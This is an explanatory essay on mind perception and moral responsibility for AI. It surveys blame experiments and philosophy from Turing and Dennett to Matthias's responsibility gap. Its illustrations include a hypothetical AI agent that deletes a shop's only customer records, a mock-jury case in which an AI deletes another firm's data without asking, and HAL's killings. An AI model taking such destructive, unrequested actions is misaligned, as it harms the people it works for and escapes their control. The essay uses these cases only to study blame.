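# Does believing that machines have minds lead people to hold them morally responsible?

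## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for seeing an entity as having mental capacities, such as planning, knowing or feeling, whether or not it has them. People readily perceive minds in one another and in dogs, but less so and less consistently in computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a person bears moral responsibility when they act voluntarily, the result matters morally, and praise or blame is a fitting response. Western philosophers have mostly reserved moral responsibility for human beings.

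The claim at issue has three steps. First, a person believes that a machine thinks. Second, that belief leads the person to treat the machine as a moral agent, something that can do wrong and deserve blame for it. Third, once people accept machines as moral agents, they give them more autonomy.

Each step can occur without the others. People may believe that a chess program thinks but find it silly to blame the program for a bad move. They may also curse a printer without believing it has a mind. A company may let software approve refunds unsupervised because supervisors cost money, even if nobody there considers the software a moral agent.

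The link between perceived mind and moral standing is also loose in ratings of real AI systems, where the two tended to rise together but ranked the systems differently. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) had 975 US residents each rate half of a list of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Among the AI systems, Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest for planning and self-control but fairly low for the capacity to do right or wrong. Of the 14, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest for that capacity, about the same as a chimpanzee.

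"Autonomy" has two meanings here. Engineers use it for a system's ability to carry out complex tasks without human involvement, which a company can increase by switching off a confirmation prompt. Moral philosophers use it for acting on one's own thoughts and motives. Perceived autonomy is closer to the philosophers' sense. It is the degree to which people see an agent as choosing its own goals or means, free of outside control.

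### One loss, four questions

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software. "Agent" here is an industry term and doesn't imply moral agency. An employee tells the agent to free up space on the shop's server. It deletes eleven years of customer records, nobody has kept a backup, and the shop loses a season's orders.

*Did it cause the loss?* In the plain sense it did, because without the deletion the shop would still have its records. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, and it doesn't imply fault. A burst pipe in the server room could also have been causally responsible for the loss. Several things can be causally responsible at once, and here the employee's vague instruction and the programmer's failure to build in a warning were also causes.

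The employee might say that the program "thought the files were junk". This may only be the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, or the employee may really see a mind there. Following a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, psychologists commonly divide perceived mind into mental agency (the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself) and experience (the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, pleasure or fear). Whether the shop's program understood what the records were for is roughly a question about mental agency, and whether it felt bad afterwards is one about experience. People attribute a little mental agency to machines but almost no experience. Ladak and colleagues measured mental agency by asking how far an entity can make plans, work towards goals and exercise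 self-control, and experience by asking about physical or emotional pain and pleasure. Participants rated every AI system above inanimate objects on mental agency, but rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

Knowledge matters because people ordinarily excuse someone who caused a harm but could not have known it would happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and weigh the likely consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise.

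The question *Is it to blame?* combines a question about moral agency with one about blame. Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong, and so to be a candidate for praise or blame. Blame is the judgment that an agent is at fault for a particular wrong. A careful surgeon whose patient dies is a moral agent but blameless, while a baby who pulls down a lamp is not a moral agent. The shop's owner could therefore excuse the program on the grounds that software cannot do wrong, or that it can but the instruction was hopelessly vague. Questionnaires do not always separate moral agency from blame. One of the two questions Ladak and colleagues used to measure moral agency asks how far the entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome, which is close to asking about blame.

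Moral patiency is the capacity to be wronged or treated rightly. The customers have it. The program has it too if the owner, by wiping it in anger, would wrong the program and not just waste money. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a learning machine does harm that no human could have foreseen or prevented, so that no human seems fairly to blame.

Liability is the legal duty to answer or pay for a harm, and someone can be liable without being to blame. An employer, for example, may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. The program owns nothing it could pay with. It is also not a legal person under current American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains, so it cannot be a defendant, however angry a jury may be with it. Unless some person or company pays, the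 shop bears the loss.

The everyday word "responsible" has several meanings, so survey wording matters a great deal. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, split responsibility into eight notions and asked about 400 people to apply them to human judges and AI programs in bail cases. The notions included cause (whether the agent's decision led to the outcome), blame (whether the agent should be blamed) and liability (whether the agent should compensate those harmed). The answers fell mostly into two clusters. Participants gave humans clearly more responsibility than AI programs in the sense of having the task, the authority, the skills or the obligation. They ascribed cause, blame and liability about equally to both, though blame and liability were also the notions they ascribed least. Whether people hold AI less responsible than humans or about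 equally responsible therefore depends on which notion is measured.

### What people attribute, and what they ought to

Even if ninety people in a hundred blame the shop's program, whether they are right depends on what the program is and what blame requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some people are inclined to anthropomorphise computers (attribute human characteristics to them) and to treat them as if they were moral agents. It also reports, without contradiction, that most philosophers deny that present computers are moral agents, if being one would make them morally responsible.

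The two questions are easy to confuse because survey items often use the word "should". A participant who agrees that an AI program should be blamed is making a moral judgment, but the number of participants who agree is a psychological finding. Researchers also could not predict a juror's verdict from a proof, even a conclusive one, that machines cannot deserve blame.

Explicitly believing that a machine has a mind also differs from merely treating it as if it had one. The shop's employee may firmly deny that the program has a mind an hour after calling it an idiot and telling it to be ashamed of itself. A questionnaire about whether the program can plan or feel pain measures the explicit belief, but the scolding may come from habit, frustration, or a half-belief that the employee would reject on reflection. If blame depended on explicit belief in a mind, people who deny that the program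 has one would not blame it.

Blame ratings are hard to classify as either belief or behaviour, because people give up nothing by ticking a box and may do it to express a considered verdict or simple annoyance. The reasons people write down help a little in interpreting the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues gave mock jurors a case much like the shop's, in which an AI system, told to fix a slow restaurant website, deleted the data of another business on the same server. In about 37% of the verdicts in that case, jurors assigned some fault to the AI system. One juror gave it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% while pointing out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Neither reason depends on whether the system has a mind, although the first juror does treat it as something that ought to have asked.

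### How researchers test the link

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge short written cases that differ in one controlled respect. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, described a hospital whose AI system classified a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. Some participants read that a doctor eventually examined her and prescribed medication, while others read that she died before getting proper care. Because participants are randomly assigned an ending, researchers can attribute a reliable difference in blame to it. But participants read only a few sentences about strangers and have nothing at stake. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, concedes that such judgments may not match people's reactions to real incidents.

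A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relation. In Joo's first study, 180 people read cases based on real incidents, and those who saw more mental agency in the AI system also assigned it more of the responsibility (a correlation of 0.36; for experience it was 0.39). Belief in a mind may have led people to blame the system, or wanting a culprit may have led them to see a mind in it. The second explanation is plausible because, in psychological work cited in Lima and colleagues' bail paper, people who could find no intentional agent to hold responsible inferred intentions in other entities. A third factor, such as an interest in science fiction, might also raise both. Nguyen and colleagues found much weaker correlations, 0.12 for mental agency and 0.11 for experience, neither clearly different from zero. But they asked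 about the AI systems participants use in daily life, and people may see a different sort of mind in their own chatbot than in a program whose responsibility they are asked to judge.

Researchers can avoid much of this through manipulation, which means changing how much mind people perceive and measuring whether blame changes too. In Joo's second study, one group read about Tay, an AI system described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog, while the other read about a nameless program that did the same wrong. The group that read about Tay rated the system's mind higher (3.03 against 2.31 on a 7-point scale) and its fault higher too (3.03 against 2.36). Manipulation cannot guarantee that perceived mind caused the difference in blame, since a name and a dog may also change how people see the system in other ways. Joo checked three of these and found no difference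 in how much people liked, trusted or feared the system.

Mediation is a statistical account in which one factor affects an outcome through a second factor. Suppose people blame the shop's program more when they read that it runs unsupervised, because lack of supervision makes it seem more like a thinking thing. Researchers estimate the link from the description to perceived mind and the link from perceived mind to blame, then multiply them. If the word "unsupervised" raises perceived mind by 1 point, and each point of perceived mind goes with 0.4 points more blame among people who read the same description, then the estimated effect through perceived mind is 0.4 points of blame. If blame rose by 0.5 points in all, the other 0.1 came about in some other way. The link from mind to blame is still a correlation, because the researcher assigned the description at random but did not assign people's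 views of the program's mind. Blaming the program may lead people to see a mind in it, or something else could cause both.

### Ratings and shares

Researchers measure blame either by asking for a separate rating of each party or by asking people to divide 100% of the blame among all the parties, and the choice can change the apparent result. In the example of the deleted records, a participant rates the AI agent 4, the programmer 6 and the company that made the agent 6 on separate 7-point scales. Each party's share is its rating divided by the sum of the ratings, 16, so the agent gets 25% of the blame and the other two get 37.5% each. If the participant comes to believe that the agent has a mind and raises only its rating to 6, each party's share becomes one third. The programmer's and the company's shares fall even though their ratings stay the same.

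| | AI agent | Programmer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Share before | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Rating after | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Share after | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

This participant thinks exactly as badly of the humans and the company as before, even though the programmer's and the company's shares of the blame have each fallen by about four percentage points. Somebody who saw only the shares would wrongly report scapegoating, in which blaming one party reduces the blame on another.

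Joo's experiments ran into this difficulty. When participants divided up 100%, the company's share was smaller if the AI system seemed more human. In the third study, the AI's share rose from 5.8% to 10.2% and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. In the second study, where participants gave separate ratings, the company's rating rose from 5.63 to 6.04, though the rise was too small to be statistically reliable. If that study's average ratings are converted into shares, the company's share falls from 30.0% to 29.6%, even though its rating rose.

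The fixed total probably doesn't explain all of the drop in the company's share of the blame. If the AI's gain in the third study had reduced everyone else's share proportionally, the company's would have fallen only to about 28%. Either having to divide blame changes how people think about it, or some participants really did excuse the company. The difference only just passed the usual statistical threshold, on a one-sided test with 101 participants, so it is weak evidence either way.

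Shares also cannot show blame rising for everyone at once. Lima and colleagues used separate ratings in the hospital experiment, and the patient's death raised blame for the AI system, its developer and the hospital together. This is possible because moral blame has no fixed total. If two burglars plan a break-in, having a partner does not halve the guilt of either. Compensation is different because the shop's loss is a definite amount and somebody has to bear each part of it. For this reason, the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues worked in percentages that measure legally relevant fault, which need not match how badly a juror thinks of anyone. To find out whether blaming a machine excuses the people who made it, a researcher needs separate ratings as well as shares.

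## Turing's forecast and Dennett's intentional stance, 1950 to 1997

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He did not predict that people would blame machines. He listed telling right from wrong among the abilities that sceptics denied to machines, along with falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Sceptics, he remarked, usually gave no support for these denials.

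Turing also refused to let public opinion decide whether machines think. He argued that if the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" settled the question, a Gallup poll could answer it, an idea he called absurd. He did not explain why, but the poll's result might change between 1950 and 2000 without any change in the machines.

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with what he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This forecast did not come true on time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed the programs that competed in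 the 1990s for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the game.

Turing's forecast about words could still come true while machines were failing the imitation game. Sandis and Harper (2021), in *The AI of the Beholder*, take him to be predicting that people would speak of computers thinking, and that the meaning of "thinking" would by then have shifted enough to make this uncontroversial. In their view this has happened, even for very basic machines. Their reading fits Turing's remark, one sentence earlier, that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But Turing predicted a change in educated opinion as well as in the use of words, and the two could have different effects on blame. If "thinking" now covers whatever a satnav does while it works out a route, a driver can say that the satnav is thinking without holding any new belief that could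 lead to blaming it. If the driver's opinion has changed too, they may believe that the satnav understands where they are going, and that belief could lead to blame. Psychologists did not begin testing whether people who talk this way hold such beliefs until decades later.

### Whether intelligence depends on the judge

Philosophers disagree about what a machine would prove by doing well in the imitation game. On the usual reading, the game tests the machine's behaviour, and the interrogator measures it. Proudfoot (2022) argues in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that for Turing, intelligence depended partly on the response of the person judging it. Her main evidence is a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard a thing's behaviour as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the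 thing's properties. If we can explain and predict the behaviour, he added, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence.

Some philosophers similarly hold that a lemon is yellow if it looks yellow to people with normal eyesight in normal light, so one person's opinion under a red lamp does not count. In Proudfoot's version for machines, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on the topic. Passing is sufficient but not necessary, since Turing allowed that a thinking machine might fail. The game also controls for some of the interrogator's biases. It hides the machine, so its looks cannot count against it. An interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will tend to see one in both the human and the machine, which gives the machine no advantage.

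Peter Millican, one of the philosophers Proudfoot answers, takes "emotional" as a warning about prejudice that judges should overcome. Another, Shlomo Danziger, thinks that what mattered to Turing was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. Turing's dismissal of a Gallup poll is good evidence against Danziger, because a poll would measure what society sees. The case against Millican is less clear, because the 1948 sentence concerns how far people *regard* something as intelligent, and they can be wrong about that. Proudfoot has better evidence in the design of the game. The machine succeeds by winning over the interrogator, which would be an odd test if the interrogator's response were merely a source of error.

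Even if Proudfoot is right, a machine's intelligence would depend on judgments made under controlled conditions, not on whatever its users think. Turing proposed no similar test for guilt. He expected resistance to the idea of machine thought, because people who learn how a machine does something tend to say that it wasn't thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reacted this way in 1996, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter had believed that chess required thought and now concluded that it did not.

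### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat a machine as if it thinks. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies for predicting it, which he called stances. For example, the player might leave a pawn undefended as bait, so that if the computer's queen takes it, the player can trap the queen two moves later.

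A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the computer's moves from the actual state of its parts and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace the electric currents through the whole computer until it printed a move, but no human could finish the calculation. The physical stance is mainly useful for breakdowns. A player who notices that the computer is unplugged or full of flood water can predict that it will not make a move.

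From the *design stance*, the player predicts the machine's moves from its program, assuming that the machine will run it properly. A player who has read the program and knows that it looks only one move ahead and always captures an undefended piece predicts that the queen will take the pawn. Typists adopted the same stance when they expected a bell near the end of each line without looking inside the typewriter. Such predictions fail if the machine breaks down.

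From the *intentional stance*, the player ignores the program and asks what a rational opponent would do. The player first attributes goals to the computer, such as winning and keeping its queen. The player then considers the constraints set by the rules of chess and the information or misinformation the computer has, which may include the positions of the pieces and perhaps the player's weaknesses. Finally, the player works out the best move given all this and predicts that the computer will make it. In this case, the player predicts that the computer will not take the pawn with its queen.

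This prediction is wrong for the greedy program, because the intentional stance assumes good design as well as working parts. It is probably right for a strong program, and the player may have no other way to make it. According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complex by 1971 for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player who discovers a weakness in the computer can lower their estimate of its rationality, as they would with a human opponent.

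The intentional stance is justified because its predictions come true often enough to be useful. Nobody has to adopt it towards a chess computer, but a player who declines must, in Dennett's words, "accept its checkmates". The same person can, without contradiction, adopt the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

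The success of the stance does not settle whether the computer really has beliefs, is conscious or belongs among moral agents. Someone who prefers to speak of its "information" and "goal-specifications" will do the same calculation and predict the same move. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can predict in this way an *intentional system*. In a later paper he includes a potted ivy that "seeks" the light, and a thermostat also qualifies. If the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 17 degrees and "wants" it at 20, one can predict that it will switch on the heating, though its design is so simple that the talk of wanting saves no effort. The stance may save considerable effort with the furniture shop's AI agent. An employee can use it to predict which folder the agent will delete next without having decided whether the agent deserves blame for deleting the last one.

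### Managing and resenting

Blaming someone involves more than predicting what they will do. Strawson (1962) explained what else it involves in *Freedom and Resentment* by contrasting two attitudes that people take towards one another. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are *reactive attitudes*, which respond to the good or ill will that people show us. If a stranger treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether they slipped or acted out of spite, but you have something to resent only if they acted out of spite. With the *objective attitude*, one sees a person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson wrote that if you see someone only in this way, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". People commonly take this attitude towards very young children and those with severe mental illness.

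People may treat a machine the same way whether or not they resent it. One shop owner might shut down an AI agent to prevent further losses, while another might do so because they think it let the shop down badly and deserves to be shut down. Only the second owner resents it. Talk of punishment does not show which attitude someone has, either. Proudfoot describes how Turing, in his 1948 report, proposed training machines with "pain" or "punishment" signals, each of which would cancel a provisional entry in the machine's table of instructions. A trainer could send these signals without thinking that the machine deserved them.

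Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, argued that Strawson and the British scientist Donald MacKay had both conflated two choices, adopting the intentional stance toward a system and viewing it as a member of the moral community. MacKay thought that once people deal with a system as one person deals with another, it has become "one of us" and they may no longer feel free to dismantle it. Dennett replied that adopting the intentional stance has no moral dimension. Nobody does anything monstrous by taking apart the computer they play chess with, or even a robot with which they have long conversations. He called the second choice the *personal stance*, which presupposes the intentional stance but does not follow from it.

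In Dennett's example, a hunter stalks a tiger by imagining what he would do if he were the one being hunted. He treats the tiger as a rational agent, perhaps very successfully, and then shoots it. One may disapprove, but it would be hard to call him inconsistent. Emotional warmth doesn't distinguish the stances either. A chess player can coldly attribute plans to an opponent, and a car owner may dote on the car without attributing any plans to it.

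Dennett allowed that the personal stance might often be "psychologically irresistible" for someone who had already adopted the intentional stance. He therefore accepted something close to the second step of the claim about machine minds as a guess about human psychology, but denied that logic requires it. His only support for the guess was the sympathy people feel for a wily animal. His examples are also about what we may do to the computer or the tiger, which is a matter of moral patiency, not blame.

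The same paper bears on the common excuse that a machine only does what its mechanism makes it do. Dennett thought that a physical explanation of behaviour does not in general displace an explanation by reasons. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had argued that a complete physical theory of the nervous system would refute all explanations of behaviour by purposes, and some cases seem to support him. Suppose a man never says the word "father", and his friends suspect a bet while a psychoanalyst suspects hatred. If a surgeon then finds a small lesion in the speech centre of his brain, everyone stops looking for his reasons and stops holding him responsible. Dennett thought such cases were misleading. If he is right, a machine is not excused just because it runs a program, any more than a person is excused just because the brain is made of neurons, so the chess computer must lack something else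 that responsibility requires.

### Six conditions for being a person

Dennett tried to identify what is missing in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976). By a person in the moral sense he meant an agent who is accountable and has both rights and responsibilities. He took six conditions from earlier philosophers and argued that each is necessary:

1. A person is rational.
2. Others can attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to a person.
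3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the stance that others take towards it.
4. A person can return that stance.
5. A person can communicate in language.
6. A person is conscious in a special way, which some philosophers identify with self-consciousness.

Anything that meets one of the first three conditions meets them all, because an intentional system is by definition something that others can successfully treat as rational and as having beliefs and desires. Chess computers, thermostats and ivy all meet these three conditions. Each later condition depends on the ones before it.

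A thing can return the stance only if it has beliefs or desires about the beliefs and desires of others, which Dennett calls second-order. A dog that wants its supper and believes that begging will produce it has only first-order states, but wanting its master to *believe* that it is hungry would be a second-order desire. Dennett's rule is to attribute the simplest states that will explain the behaviour. Most begging is therefore first-order, because the dog may treat its master as a machine that supplies food when begged. A chess program that picks the strongest move it can find is also first-order, because its "beliefs" about the board can explain all its play without any view of what its opponent believes.

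Language requires a third level. Dennett relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis, in which a speaker intends the listener to recognise what the speaker intends. If a child has broken some china, one parent might leave the pieces where the other will find them. The other parent can learn about the breakage this way without ever realising that the pieces were left there on purpose. A parent who tells the other about the china, however, wants the intention to inform to be recognised. Typing commands in Fortran, a programming language, did not count as communication in this sense, because the programmer got results whether or not the machine recognised anyone's intentions. Dennett allowed that later computers might be different.

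Dennett connects responsibility to the sixth condition. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, he argues that people are responsible for an intentional action only if they were aware of it under the description for which others hold them responsible, because otherwise they cannot say why they did it. Others can argue only with people who can give reasons, and someone who cannot listen to reason about a matter cannot be held responsible for it. Dennett also draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argues that persons can want to have different desires, like a smoker who wishes that cigarettes had no appeal. Dennett thinks that changing one's desires means reasoning with oneself as one would with somebody else.

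The shop's AI agent may have registered that it was freeing space on a server without registering that it was destroying the only copy of eleven years of records. If so, by Anscombe's condition it would not be responsible for destroying the records as an intentional action. Dennett adds in a note that people are also responsible for consequences they should have foreseen. But this is because they were already responsible for the actions that led to those consequences, so a machine that fails the sixth condition cannot be negligent either.

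Dennett considers all six conditions necessary for being a person, but he denies that meeting them guarantees it. He regards the concept of a person as an ideal that human beings only approximate, and he thinks any threshold would be arbitrary. The difficulty is worst when someone has done wrong, because evidence that he knowingly and freely did something terrible is also evidence that he is not fully rational, and so a reason to doubt that he is a person in the full sense.

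The philosopher David Wilson points out that Dennett attributes second- and third-order states on the same practical grounds as simple beliefs. If the easiest way to predict a machine is to suppose that it has beliefs about its user's beliefs, it is a second-order system in the only sense Dennett recognises. The conditions therefore exclude the chess programs of 1976 because their abilities were too limited, and a more capable machine could meet more of the conditions.

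### The case of HAL

Dennett's chapter *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) applied these ideas to a machine that kills. The MIT Press Reader reprinted the chapter in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the astronaut Frank Poole and three hibernating crew members before the surviving astronaut, Dave, disconnects it.

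The chapter opens with a 1981 report in a Philadelphia newspaper that a malfunctioning robotic arm had killed a repairman at a Kawasaki factory in Japan by pushing him into a milling machine, and that he had not followed the instructions for shutting the robot down. Dennett asks why an American newspaper would cover an industrial accident in Japan. He answers that in the public imagination a robot might have a mind, and so might be capable of murder as well as of causing a death.

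English and American criminal law mark this difference with the term *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Apart from negligence, it consists of purposes and beliefs. The law does not require a capacity for remorse, so an unfeeling killer is as guilty as an emotional one. On this account, a machine that felt nothing could still be guilty if it had the right purposes and beliefs. Dennett thought many computer programs already had simple versions of both.

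Dennett gives Deep Blue the credit for winning the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, because it found winning moves that its designers had not found. He does not think it could deserve blame, because a program that can only make legal chess moves cannot even consider cheating and so has no opportunity to do wrong. A human grandmaster can do wrong at the chessboard, for example by winning a game that he should have thrown to save a life.

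Dennett describes what Deep Blue would need to be a candidate for blame. It would have to perceive and act in the wider world, where it could help or hurt people. It would also need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it could notice its bad habits of thought, criticise them and learn better ones. A 1996 draft of the chapter cites the paper on personhood for this requirement. Deep Blue monitored itself a little, by never searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had built this in as a policy it could not reconsider. Finally, it would need some understanding of human life, though not much, because we hold many obtuse people responsible.

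A thermostat that overheats a room and kills a patient is causally responsible for the death, but it has none of these capacities and does not even know that there are patients. HAL seems to have them all. When it says "I can't rid myself of the suspicion" that something about the mission is odd, it has a suspicion, knows that it has one and has tried to get rid of it.

Dennett considers excuses for HAL that a human defendant might offer, but he gives no verdict. A fault or strain may have driven HAL insane, its training may have amounted to brainwashing that left it unable to respond to reasons, or it may have acted in self-defence. Dennett would call Dave's removal of HAL's memory units assault rather than attempted murder, because Dave did not destroy them, but HAL may not have known that the removal could be reversed. A plea of self-defence makes sense only for something that could otherwise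 have been to blame.

### Searle's objection

All of this assumes that a machine which behaves as if it had purposes and beliefs has them in the sense that matters for guilt. The philosopher John Searle denied this. In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for responding to strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. Chinese speakers outside find his answers sensible, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. He also distinguished real mental states from those we attribute only "as if", for example when we call a dry lawn thirsty. According to *Strawson's take on moral responsibility applied to Intelligent Systems* (Cromzigt, 2016), Searle regards a system that acts as if it were reasonable as a hollow shell. If he is right, HAL did not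 intend to kill Frank Poole any more than the Kawasaki arm intended to kill the repairman.

Dennett had already given his main answer in the paper on personhood, four years before the Chinese Room. He argues that if a belief must be expressible in words, or conscious, to be real, then many ordinary human beliefs are not real. He concludes that no objective test could show that a thing really has beliefs, so the charge of having only "as if" beliefs applies to human beings as much as to machines. In the chapter on HAL, he adds that nobody could follow Searle's rules by hand fast enough to keep up HAL's side of a conversation. This is true, but Searle's point does not depend on speed.

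Turing had answered an earlier form of the objection in a similar way. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, people could be sure only of their own thoughts. He wrote that in practice we avoid endless argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

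Neither reply refutes Searle. A person and a thirsty lawn may still differ even if nobody can state a satisfactory test for real beliefs, and the convention that other people think does not oblige anyone to assume that computers do. The central question is whether having a belief is more than behaving in ways that others can best predict by attributing that belief. If it is, as Searle held, people who blame a machine may be wrong about its mind even if they predict its behavior well. For Dennett, people who blame a chess program make a different mistake, because they hold responsible something they cannot reason with.

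## Philosophers on whether a moral agent needs a mind, 2001 to 2013

Dennett and Searle disagreed about whether a computer could have real purposes and beliefs, but both treated them as necessary for machine guilt. Between 2001 and 2013, several philosophers tried to avoid that dispute. Some argued that a machine could be a moral agent without a mind. Others argued that people could have good reasons to hold a machine responsible whatever was going on inside it.

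Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders of Oxford were among the first to consider whether a moral agent needs a mind. Their *Artificial Evil* (2001) started from the traditional division between moral evil, which humans produce, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine. They thought software acting on its own in computer networks was producing new cases that mixed the two.

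### Moral agents without minds

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be interactive, meaning it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An email filter could meet all three criteria. It files messages as they arrive, deletes old spam at midnight without prompting, and changes its rule for recognising spam after users mark a few newsletters as legitimate. "Autonomous" means less here than it does to engineers or moral philosophers, since it covers anything that can change its state without a stimulus, including a cuckoo clock.

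Whether something meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A user who sees only which messages disappear will find that the filter's rule has changed. A programmer who can also see the filter's table of suspicious words may find one fixed rule, which adds up scores from whatever the table contains. The filter is therefore adaptable, and so an agent, only at the user's level.

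To get from agents to moral agents, they treat morality as a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If a spam filter's threshold is five genuine messages destroyed in a day, the filter is good until the first day it destroys six, and then it is evil. Somebody still has to decide how many destroyed messages are acceptable.

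Floridi and Sanders keep the usual idea that a moral agent can do right or wrong, but drop its link to praise and blame. Coeckelbergh (2009) reports in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that they think dogs and artificial systems can be moral agents, and accountable as sources of good and evil, without being morally responsible. Roughly, holding the filter accountable means identifying it as the source of the lost messages, which gives its owner a reason to correct or remove it. The owner can do this without deciding whether the filter has a mind, but has no grounds for resenting it. Their theory therefore allows moral agents to be mindless, but doesn't support the view that such agents deserve blame.

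A critic might reply that a broken smoke alarm also causes harm and falls short of a standard, yet nobody calls it a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders can answer that the alarm is not adaptable. But they would need to explain why the ability to change its own rules makes a moral difference if it brings no understanding of right and wrong. They widen the definition mainly because this lets people discuss the conduct of animals, software and organisations without settling what goes on in their minds. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) suggests that there is probably more moral agency in governments, parties and companies than in the lives of millions of individuals.

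Coeckelbergh objects that the approach is less independent of the human point of view than it looks, because people decide what counts as a system. People also choose the level of abstraction. A court deciding whether the filter was a moral agent would first have to choose whether to look at it from a user's or a programmer's point of view. Floridi and Sanders could say that the purpose of the inquiry settles this, but if the purpose is to find out who deserves blame, the programmer's view seems at least as relevant as the user's.

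### Harm with nobody to blame

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias had already argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this was happening. He writes that responsibility for machines traditionally follows control. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. People who burn down their own house with an ordinary candle are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

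This practice rests on two of the usual conditions of responsibility, knowledge of the facts and control over what happens. Sometimes nobody meets both. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. Again it falls into a hole, but this time neither the operator nor the programmer meets the conditions. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and so had no control. The programmer wrote a sensible program without mistakes, but the vehicle chose its route partly from records it had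 made on Mars, which the programmer could not have known about.

In another of his cases, a lift in an office tower learns from traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

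Matthias expected such cases to multiply. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer must permit them. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, contains no list of what it has learned, so people can check it only by testing it. Human supervisors often cannot help, because the machine has more information than they do or works too fast, as when one program controls sixteen lifts. He also thought most citizens would be unwilling to do without such machines. He concluded that it would be unjust to hold any human responsible for a growing class of harms.

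He did not conclude that people should blame the machines. In a note, he set aside whether machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. A responsibility gap may tempt people to blame a machine, but it is no reason to think the machine deserves blame.

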